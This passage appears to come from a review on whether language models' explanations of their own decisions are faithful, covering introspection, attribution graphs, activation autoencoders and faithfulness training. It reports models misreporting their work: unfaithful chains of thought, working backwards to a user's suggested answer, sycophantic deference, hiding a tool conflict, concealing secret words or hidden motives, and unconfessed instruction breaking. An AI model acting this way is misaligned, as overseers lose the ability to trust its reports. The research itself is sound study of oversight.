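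An edit can succeed without showing where the model's decision changes. If the assistant says that it would have approved the applicant on an income of ten million, it is probably right, but she still doesn't know the lowest income it would have accepted. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore measured how much larger each edit was than necessary. They simplified three datasets to between two and four attributes so that they could record each of seven models' answers for every possible combination of values, such as all 1,920 combinations of age and education in the income data.

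Let $x$ be the original case, $x'$ the model's edited version and $x^*$ the nearest case that the model really answers differently. With $d$ for the distance between two cases, the excess distance is

$d(x, x') - d(x, x^*)$.

Distance is scaled so that 1 spans the full range of the data. Suppose income is the only attribute and ranges from 0 to 100,000, the applicant earns 30,000, and the assistant approves loans for incomes of 32,000 or more. If it gives 80,000 as the income she needs, the edit works but has an excess distance of $0.50 - 0.02 = 0.48$. If it gives 31,000, the edit fails because she would still be refused.

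The models made both kinds of error. When asked only for a change that would reverse its answer, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded every time, but its average excess distances were 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 on the three datasets. To raise a house's predicted price above 1.5 million dollars, it proposed the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46 per cent of cases.

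When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. Their average success rate on the income data fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Across all models and datasets, only 15 per cent of these edits matched the nearest case that would have worked.

Unstable answers don't explain the failures. When the experimenters reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, 91 per cent of its failed edits failed under every wording. The model's answer changed at a consistent point, but the model couldn't identify it.

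More capable models did no better in the 2025 experiments, which seems to conflict with *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026), where larger models succeeded more often. The 2026 study compared ten models within the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, while the 2025 study compared models from different developers. The 2026 study's tasks may also have been easier. A model can often reverse its verdict on a film review by replacing a few words of praise with criticism, and nobody can list every possible review to find the smallest edit that would have worked. Larger models may therefore get better at reversing their answers without getting better at identifying exactly where those answers change. Both studies used models that are now old, so neither establishes how well the newest ones would do.

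The 2026 study also tested instructing the model to identify the evidence behind its answer before editing the text. The instruction made the edits smaller. It also made the explanations more plausible, since the edits fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but less faithful, since the edits reversed the answer less often.

### Whether an explanation settles the answer

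An explanation can improve predictions without settling what the system will decide. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked models to name the three most important factors in a decision, then measured how necessary and how sufficient the factors were. A factor is necessary to the extent that the decision changes without it, and sufficient to the extent that the decision stays the same when the other changeable information is removed. The three factors that models named were not reliably the three strongest on either measure.

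Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, applied the idea of sufficiency to whole explanations. According to their slides, the model first answers a question and explains its answer. It then reads the explanation, writes other inputs that the same explanation could fit, and answers those too. The experimenters compare the new answers with the original one. Suppose the loan assistant said it refused an applicant because of low income. It would then invent other applicants who fitted that explanation and decide their cases. If it approved many of them, low income was not enough to determine the refusal.

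Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, whenever an explanation leaves the output undetermined, it can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another. Suppose the assistant refuses people with low incomes in the north of a city and approves them in the south. "Her income is too low" settles the decision if everyone with a low income lives in the north, but if half of them live in the south, approval and refusal are equally likely. Letting the model write the alternative inputs determines the population, in a way that Nguyen and colleagues consider favourable to the model.

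Even so, they found that explanations were generally insufficient, and that larger or more accurate models did hardly any better. This is compatible with the gains in prediction, because an explanation that raises an observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent is useful but still leaves her wrong in about one case in five.

An explanation could pass the test without being true. If all the low-income applicants the assistant generated lived in postcodes it disfavoured, it would refuse them all, and the false explanation would pass. An explanation that simply copied out the whole application would also pass.

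### From prediction to cause

The prediction experiments have a similar problem. As Rudin warned, an explanation can name the wrong factor and still predict well if that factor is correlated with the right one. If nearly everyone in the disfavoured postcodes had a low income, pairs of real records would seldom expose the assistant's false explanation, because few pairs would differ in postcode but not in income. Changing only the postcode in a record would expose the false explanation, though the altered record might describe an unusual applicant. Realistic pairs are better for testing whether an explanation will help with the cases an officer is likely to see, and artificial pairs are better for finding what caused the decision.

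For Qwen 3 32B, the gain from explanations shrank as the second question became less similar to the first, so an explanation of a decision about one applicant is less helpful for predicting the decision about a very different applicant. The wording of the question mattered less. When Mayne and colleagues introduced the same model in three ways, for example as a physician or a cardiologist, its gain on three of the datasets stayed between 26 and 30 per cent. Herrewijnen and colleagues complain that tests of faithfulness rarely measure sensitivity to wording separately.

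Nearly all these experiments use cases with a short list of attributes and two possible answers. When Mayne and colleagues tried short written scenarios about social stereotypes, the gain was 9 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 3 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35 per cent for each in the main study. The subject may be part of the reason, since explanations also did badly on the moral dilemmas.

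*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used less structured tasks, studying mistakes and odd behaviour in response to open-ended requests. Five predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation with or without the model's explanation of its behaviour, then predicted how that behaviour would differ if the request changed. Explanations from the two models tested, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, did not improve the predictions. After the Qwen models received training meant to improve their explanations, the weak predictors did better and the strong ones did worse, because the Qwen models now made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

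## Evidence from inside the model

The loan officer may predict the assistant's decisions correctly from an explanation that names the wrong factor. Researchers with access to the model can look in its internal activity for the factor that actually influenced the decision. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Activations contain the model's intermediate results, but the numbers are unlabeled. Researchers must work out what the numbers represent before comparing them with what the model wrote.

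### Why the written steps can differ from the computation

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe someone who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses his memory every ten seconds. In each interval he can read the board and add one word. He will probably write down results and leave out the mental arithmetic behind them, and he may use abbreviations that only he understands. A visitor who reads the finished board could easily misunderstand how he solved the problem.

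A language model works under a similar limit, because it computes each new token from only the text so far. The text therefore has to contain what the model needs to continue, but it doesn't have to describe what the model did.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The usual rule computes each number from all the earlier ones, so that 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. Another standard formula gets 42 by multiplying 14 by 3. Programs using either rule would leave the same six numbers on the board, so nobody could tell from the board which rule was used. A program might also work out two numbers at a time and write only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. Or it might add 10 to every number before writing it and subtract 10 after reading it. The board would then show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which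 would look wrong, but the program would still report 42.

These programs show only what could happen in a language model. Levy and colleagues deny that a model's written reasoning is a faithful explanation, but they accept that training on ordinary language may make models more likely to use words in their ordinary sense. In the experiments where researchers inserted mistakes into chains of thought, models relied on their written steps much more in some tasks than in others.

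A model has access to more of its earlier processing than the whiteboard comparison suggests. When it processes the same text again, it arrives at the same activations (in practice, software stores them to save time). If the loan officer asks for a reason, the computation that writes the reply therefore has access to the activations from the moment of the refusal, whereas the man at the whiteboard has no access to his earlier thoughts.

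### Tracing an answer back through the model

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal features that led to an output and how they influenced one another. A feature is a pattern in the activations that responds to something recognizable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 5. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

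*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) takes as its standard an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph of the model's internal features showed a Texas feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and activated a California feature instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should have made no difference.

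The same study examined how the model adds 36 and 59 when it writes no steps. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the sum and one to work out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. For example, if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit must be 5, only 95 fits. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The study suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing it internally.

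No experiment on prediction would have caught this, because an observer who believed the schoolbook explanation would correctly predict the model's answer to every sum that the model got right. The explanation is also a good justification of the answer 95. It is false only as an account of what the model did, and the researchers could see that only by looking inside the model.

They also compared three pieces of written reasoning that look much the same on the page.

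| What the model had to work out | What it wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | The correct value, as a step | The model carried out the step |
| The cosine of a large number | A value, as if it had calculated it | No sign of a calculation |
| The cosine of a large number, after the user suggested a final answer | A value that leads to the user's answer | The model worked backwards from the suggestion |

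In the last case, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The remaining step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. An experiment with planted hints can show that a suggestion changed the answer. The graph also shows that the suggestion determined the step that was supposed to support the answer. This chain of thought might pass a test that checks only whether the answer depends on it, because 4 does follow from 0.8.

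Attribution graphs also have limits. To draw one, researchers first train a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the original with parts that people can interpret. Šekrst and Geld point out that two mechanisms can give the same outputs but work differently, so the graph primarily explains the replacement model. Interventions reduce this problem because the original model gave the answer "Sacramento". They don't remove it, because the features that the researchers changed came from the replacement model.

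The names of features can also mislead. Researchers usually name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most, so the name may describe something that tends to occur with the real trigger. A feature labelled "low income" in the loan assistant might actually respond to poor neighbourhoods. Each graph covers a single prompt and takes a lot of human work to interpret. Researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A graph backed by interventions could show whether the postcode or the income led to the refusal of one application, but not that the next refusal came about in the same way.

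### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) tested whether models can introspect. The researchers trained one model to predict facts about its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the same facts about the first model, using the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers more accurately than the second model predicted them. When the researchers then altered the first model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed accordingly.

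The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones. It could also involve little self-knowledge, because a model could silently answer the hypothetical question and report on the result without knowing why it would answer that way. In the prediction experiments with current models, too, a model's own explanations helped observers only slightly more than another model's explanations did.

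In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed models' internal states directly. The experimenter records a model's activations for a known concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracts its activations for ordinary text. The resulting numbers represent the concept. The experimenter adds them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asks whether the model notices anything unusual. The concept appears nowhere in the conversation, so the model can't get it from the text. After the experimenter added the numbers for "all capitals", one model described something related to loudness or shouting.

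In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the most capable models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from 2025, generally did best. Even the strongest model detected and correctly named the concept in only about 20 per cent of trials, and Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable.

A model's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate, because a model that always reported an injection would never miss one. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. A positive report from such a model is good evidence of an injection, but a negative report is only weak evidence that there was none. Suppose experimenters inject a concept in half of all trials, and the model detects 20 per cent of the injections with no false alarms. When it reports nothing unusual,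 there is still a 44 per cent chance that they injected something.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the experimenter put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said it had not. If the experimenter had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, the model more often said it had meant to write the word and made up a reason for it. Its report evidently depended on its earlier activations, as introspection requires, but access to these activations doesn't prevent confabulation.

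Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiments on large open-source models and found a more limited ability. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify what it was. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". They also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept.

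An alarm of this kind would be of limited use to the loan officer, who needs to know what influenced the decision. Her situation also differs greatly from the experiments. An injected concept disturbs the model from outside, whereas the postcode would affect the refusal through the model's normal processing. A model might notice the disturbance and still be unable to report accurately on an ordinary decision. The method's great strength is that the experimenter knows the right answer because they injected the concept.

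### Reading off what a model is disposed to say

A model can only report the internal states it can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried to identify those states. They developed the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

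Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, set out the calculation. Let $h$ be an activation at an intermediate layer. Researchers change such activations very slightly (in effect, they take a derivative) and calculate how the model's final layer responds, at that token and all later ones. The average response over a large collection of ordinary text gives a table of numbers $J$. Multiplying $h$ by $J$ estimates its typical effect on the final layer, and the model's own output table $W$ turns that effect into a score for every word in its vocabulary:

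$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W \cdot \text{norm}(J h))$.

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the states the lens picks out work like the global workspace described in a theory of the human brain. In that theory, a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the finding that the reportable states lie within a band of the model's intermediate layers.

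If most of a model's processing does lie outside this workspace, some of its self-explanations are false simply because it cannot report the processing involved. The two paths that add 36 and 59 may lie outside the workspace, and if so, the model could not have described them however truthful its training had made it. The same might be true of an influence on a loan decision.

The lens scores only single tokens, so it might produce "postcode" from an activation but cannot express "people from this postcode defaulted more often last year". The table $J$ is also an average over many texts, so it may fit a particular loan application badly. And a model may be disposed to mention the postcode just because it is on the form, without having used it against anyone.

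Wang and colleagues used the lens to look for unfaithful chains of thought. For each question, they compared the model's activations as it wrote a chain labelled faithful and one labelled unfaithful. In the faithful chains, the activations stayed close to words about the problem, and words about checking became more prominent towards the end. In the unfaithful chains, the activations shifted early from the problem towards words for explaining and reporting.

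A detector trained on these patterns reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best competing methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful chains and the share of unfaithful chains that the detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

The improvement is real, but a bank could not rely on the detector alone. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 chains are unfaithful and the detector classifies 75 per cent of each kind correctly. It would flag 75 unfaithful chains and 225 faithful ones, so three out of four warnings would be false. The detector also learned from labels that other people assigned, so any systematic error in those labels would probably reappear in its results.

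### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, writes a short description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

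Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so training rewards a good round trip instead. If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the rebuilt activation, the two copies learn to minimize the average of

$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained. A system that ignored the description and always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

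This objective does not require the verbalizer's descriptions to be readable English, let alone true. Without preparation, training was unstable, and some early runs produced garbled text even while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a model would be "thinking" at a given point in a text. A penalty during later training kept the verbalizer close to this style. The preparation and the penalty make its descriptions fluent, so their fluency is not evidence that they are accurate.

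The descriptions have nevertheless led to discoveries that other methods confirmed. In one test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to run some code. The researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, so a reader would assume the tool had produced it. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a feature for "ends in 91" from the original problem had outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

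Researchers can also check a description by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the descriptions of its activations at the end of the line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. In roughly half of the attempts, the model then used "mouse" or "house" as its rhyme.

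Many of the details in the descriptions are false. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which the text did not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they then test in other ways. Used like this, autoencoders helped an automated auditor discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the data that had implanted the motive, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with autoencoders and in less than 3 per cent with only other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

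The descriptions may also reveal suspicions that a model doesn't write down, such as that it is being tested. They indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized an evaluation in 26 per cent of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. But in a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model wrote down. They didn't mention suspicion even at tokens right next to where the model had written it. So if a description of the loan assistant's activations doesn't mention the postcode, the postcode may still have had an influence.

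### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the right activation. They imagine a description that lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then gives its supposed purpose, which is to break bad news gently. The list of words may be enough to locate the activation, so the reconstructor could rebuild it equally well without the claim about its purpose. It might do nearly as well if the stated purpose were instead to estimate the reader's social class.

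The objection matters to anyone checking a self-explanation. Suppose the verbalizer describes one of the loan assistant's activations as "reading the applicant's postcode and counting it against her". The first half would be unsurprising, because the assistant has read the whole form. The officer needs to know whether the assistant counted the postcode against the applicant, and the reconstruction score may not support that claim at all.

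Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that these claims were all about the input text. Even among these, deleting false claims close to the subject worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, as Šekrst and Geld would expect if the score rewards closeness to the subject rather than truth.

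Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the difference between identifying and explaining on one publicly released autoencoder. The test used the reconstructor to select the description whose rebuilt activation was closest to the real one. This method selected the right description over descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It selected the original description over a copy with one claim made false only 60.2 per cent of the time.

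The second result comes from a small sample (n = 35), with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The true figure could be anywhere from about 47 to 73 per cent, so the judge may have done no better than chance. A human reader would probably do worse, because the judge could compare each description with the real activation. However, Denamganaï counted the autoencoder's description as the true one, although such descriptions often contain errors. The false claims also concerned only the content of the conversation, which a reader can check without an autoencoder. The experiment did not cover claims about what the model was doing, for which the tool would be most useful.

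Identifying a state can still be enough when someone wants to know what a model is hiding. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained version and had an autoencoder describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word. The researchers knew each secret and could check the result, which auditors of an ordinary model can't do.

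The lack of such a check is the harder part of the objection to answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to confirm descriptions independently, but Šekrst and Geld argue that this is hardest to do for hidden aims and deception, where descriptions are most wanted. They apply the same argument to the evidence that models suspect they are being evaluated. The measured suspicion fell when researchers made the tests more realistic, but it would also have fallen if the activation tracked only whether a prompt looked artificial, and not a belief about being tested.

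Šekrst and Geld propose separating the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains what the state does, and treating the explanation as a hypothesis until it passes a test. The method from the rhyming experiment could provide such a test. The bank's engineers could change "counting it against her" to "counting it in her favour" and rebuild the activation from both versions. If the two reconstructions were the same, the score would not support the claim about the postcode. If they differed, the engineers could add the difference to the assistant's activation and see whether the refusal became an approval.

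## Experiments that train models to explain themselves more truthfully

Once the bank's engineers know that postcodes influence the assistant's decisions, they could try to train it to say so in its explanations. Developers usually train a model on examples of good outputs, or reward it for outputs that score well. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that nobody can prepare the right explanations in advance, because the true explanation depends on how the particular model decides. For example, "Her postcode counted against her" would be a false explanation from an assistant that ignored postcodes.

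If the engineers rewarded explanations that loan officers or another language model rated highly, training could make the explanations more convincing without making them truer, because raters see only the text. Most raters would probably prefer the sentence about income. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards that depend on both what the model writes and what it does.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

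*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns simulatability into a training goal. The method rewards a chain of thought if a second language model, after reading it, can predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In the main experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the changed question leaves it out. To help the second model predict correctly, the chain must attribute the answer to the cue if, and only if, the cue changed the answer. The training doesn't penalize the model for following the cue, provided that the chain discloses it.

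When a chain misleads the observer, the model being trained gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it. Training then makes the successful chains more likely and the misleading ones less likely. If 80 per cent of the chains are good at the start and rewriting repairs 90 per cent of the rest, the model has a good example for 98 per cent of the questions.

In one test question, a woman ate the doughnut her husband was saving for breakfast, and the user suggested that this was morally acceptable. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the user both before and after training. Before training, it called the offence minor in its chain of thought. After training, it wrote there that her behaviour was inconsiderate and that the model would normally find this unacceptable, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The answer was as sycophantic as before, but a reader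 could now see why the model gave it.

Hase and Potts score the observer by

$\sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers caught} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here because the cues kept for testing changed only 16 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's answers to a set of exam questions. An observer that always predicted no influence would be right 84 per cent of the time but would score 0 on this formula.

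Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, the observer caught 12 per cent of the influenced answers before training and 87 per cent after, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Instructions helped much less. With the best prompt Hase and Potts wrote for it, another model, Qwen3-235B, still scored 25 points lower than its trained version.

The improvement carried over to a limited extent to cues and subjects that were not in the training data. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34 to 72 per cent on cues that favour an option, but only from 53 to 57 per cent on cues that count against one, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied changes, such as asking the same question about a different object. This raised the observer's accuracy by about 2 points, and on two of the four sets of questions the gain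 came from answers that were easier to predict, not from better chains. Training on cues did not help with these varied changes, nor did training on the varied changes help with cues.

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so training can also make it true by changing how the model decides. The trained model may now form its own view of the doughnut and then defer to the user, whereas the untrained model may have done neither. A loan officer would welcome a true explanation either way, but the experiment can't show whether a model can learn to report reasons it already had.

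### Rewarding the mention of what mattered

Cheah and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they train only the self-explanation that follows a decision. One of their questions asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the options are to be helpful or to take credit. The experimenters insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and see whether the answer changes. With $I$ for "the word changed the answer" and $M$ for "the explanation mentions the word", the reward is

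$r = 1$ if $M = I$, and $0$ otherwise.

The inserted word had changed the answer in half of the training cases, so a model that always or never mentioned it would score an average of 0.5. Other cases used an opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, instead of the random word.

Cheah and colleagues first trained the two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For random words, the correlation between the models' answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama, and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when these models had to explain their decisions, they still often wrote that the word had no effect. Training with the reward for mentions improved the explanations, raising the correlation between mention and influence to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. If a model mentions the word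 in half of the cases, a correlation of 0.54 means that mention and influence agree 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The results for opinions look better, at 0.66 and 0.61, but the paper reports the same pair of figures, identical to three decimal places, for both kinds of training. One pair may be a copying error, so the results for random words are safer to rely on.

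The gains extended to new sets of questions but barely to the other kind of insertion. Llama, trained on random words, reached a correlation of 0.18 when tested on opinions, which Cheah and colleagues take as a hint that it had learned a general rule about disclosing influences. But Qwen showed no such effect, and neither did Llama when trained on opinions and tested on words.

Cheah and colleagues made only one record of which insertions changed each model's answer, and they made it before training. Training alters a model, so a word that used to change its answer may stop doing so. They acknowledge that part of the gain could come from the models' decisions shifting to match more of the old records. Their paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the final scores use the trained model's decisions or the original model's. If the scores use the original's, they measure how well the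 explanations fit decisions that the trained model might no longer make.

Zaman and Srivastava's objection to counting mentions of hints also applies to this reward. In addition, a model can earn this reward by naming the influential word without saying what difference it made.

### Contradicting the explanation

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, propose a test that needs no planted influence. If an explanation is faithful, contradicting it should shift the model's answer. An earlier version, *FaithLM* (2024), gives the example of a model that says the positive poles of two magnets cannot pull each other closer, because similar poles push each other away. The experimenters put the opposite claim, that similar poles pull each other closer, in front of the question, and the model now answers yes. The explanation's score is

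$S = f(x) - f(x \mid \neg e)$,

where $f$ is the model's support for its original answer to the question $x$, and $\neg e$ is the opposite of the explanation $e$.

FaithLM improves the explanation without training the model. A second language model writes an explanation, receives a score for it, and tries again until the explained model's answer flips or the rounds run out. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 explained the answers of two small models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2. Scores rose on all three sets of questions within 20 rounds. Instructions that the method refined on one set also worked better than handwritten ones on a similar set.

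Those later tests still used the same score, which can reward an explanation that explains nothing. Suppose the explanation of a refused loan is "this applicant should not get the loan". Its opposite, "this applicant should get the loan", might well turn the refusal into an approval, and the empty explanation would then score highly. Chuang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that their score does separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. They also report that the refined explanations are closer to human-written ones, but this is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

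### Whether a gain on one measure reaches another

If training makes explanations more faithful, scores should also improve on measures not used in training. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a framework called FaithMATE. A model writes several chains of thought for each question, and the researchers use one measure to identify the most and least faithful. They train the model either to imitate the most faithful chain or to prefer it to the least faithful, then evaluate the trained model with the other measures.

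Four of the six measures disturb the chain by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with dots or rewording it. The fifth compares which words of the question mattered for the chain with which mattered for the answer. The last, which Zaman and Srivastava also used, makes the model forget a step. The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

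| Trained on | Tested on | Cases in which the score improved |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbing the chain | Forgetting a step | 40 of 48 |
| Forgetting a step | The five other measures | 47 of 55 |
| One way of disturbing the chain | Another way of disturbing it | 96 of 144 |

Scores improved in 96 of 144 cases. This is a modest result for measures that supposedly test the same property, since half of the cases would improve by chance if training had no effect. Training models to react to inserted mistakes worsened their rewording scores in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues recommend training on the forgetting measure because its gains spread more evenly. However, the better training method raised scores by an average of only 0.02 on scales with a maximum of 1.

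Larger gains are not necessarily more reassuring, because most of these measures count a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness. A model whose answers were merely easier to change would also score better. When Sun and colleagues merged two trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, its score on the test that cuts the chain short rose from 0.12 to 0.38, and its score on the dots test rose from 0.15 to 0.38. But rewording the chain, which should make no difference, also had a larger effect, shifting the probability of the model's answer by 0.040 instead of 0.022.

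An example from Sun and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell a truer chain from a more convincing one. Asked for a good way to improve health, the model chose a spa trip both before and after training. In its original chain, it wrote that spas mostly offer beauty treatments and stress relief. In the new chain, it wrote that rest is good for health and a spa trip is restful. The new chain is more convincing, but if the model chose the spa only because the other options were worse, the original was truer. The researchers concede that no measure can serve as a standard when nobody knows the model's underlying reasoning.

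### A report judged only on honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a separate report, called a confession, that a model writes after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed and reports whether the answer followed them. A second model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that broke an instruction can therefore earn reward by reporting it, without reducing the reward for its answer.

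OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025, in this way. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model in situations that differed from its training data and tempted it to misbehave. In an average of 4.4 per cent of cases, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be 10 per cent if the model broke them in 44 per cent of cases, but 40 per cent if it broke them in only 11 per cent.

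The scoring model usually can't check what happened, so training on confessions could reward text that merely looks honest. OpenAI replies that a true account backed by evidence is generally easier to produce than a false one that would satisfy the judge. Willison (2026) quotes four of the company's researchers, who compare the method to an anonymous tip line and present its success as a hypothesis. In one experiment that supports them, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The answers' scores rose under the weak judge but fell under a stronger one, while the confessions became more accurate. This is good evidence that a fallible judge doesn't always make reports less truthful, but OpenAI developed the method itself and describes its experiments as limited in scale.

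Confessions also answer a narrower question than the loan officer's. If the bank had forbidden the assistant to use postcodes, a confession might report that it had used one. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognized its mistake. An assistant that doesn't detect the postcode's influence would not report it.

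### Models whose real reasons are known

Training a model to describe its own workings is easier to judge when researchers know the right description. Hase and Potts cite Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to report the preferences behind their choices, for instance between hypothetical condos. This is much like asking people how much weight they gave to a home's size. Experimenters must know the true preferences to mark each report right or wrong. A correct report describes the pattern of a model's choices, but not necessarily the computation behind them. Hase and Potts also cite Li and colleagues (2025), who studied whether a model is better than another model at predicting what the first would have answered without a cue.

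Planted cues provide part of the same advantage. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which tries to correct explanations without further training, starts with hinted questions because the hint is a known source of unfaithfulness. But a hint is only one influence on an answer, and the researchers still don't know how the model weighed the others.

For a more convincing demonstration, the bank's engineers could build many copies of the assistant, each with a known rule for deciding loans. Some rules should be ones that people would find implausible or embarrassing. If half the copies decided by income and half by postcode, and every copy wrote "income", only half would be right, however sensible that answer sounded. The engineers would train some copies to explain themselves and test them on rules not used in that training. They could then change a copy's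 rule without retraining its explanations, and see whether the explanations changed too.

To test for introspection, researchers would also need to check whether a separate model could infer the rule equally well from the same record of decisions. The observers who judge the explanations should include strong predictors, because training that helps weak predictors can mislead strong ones.

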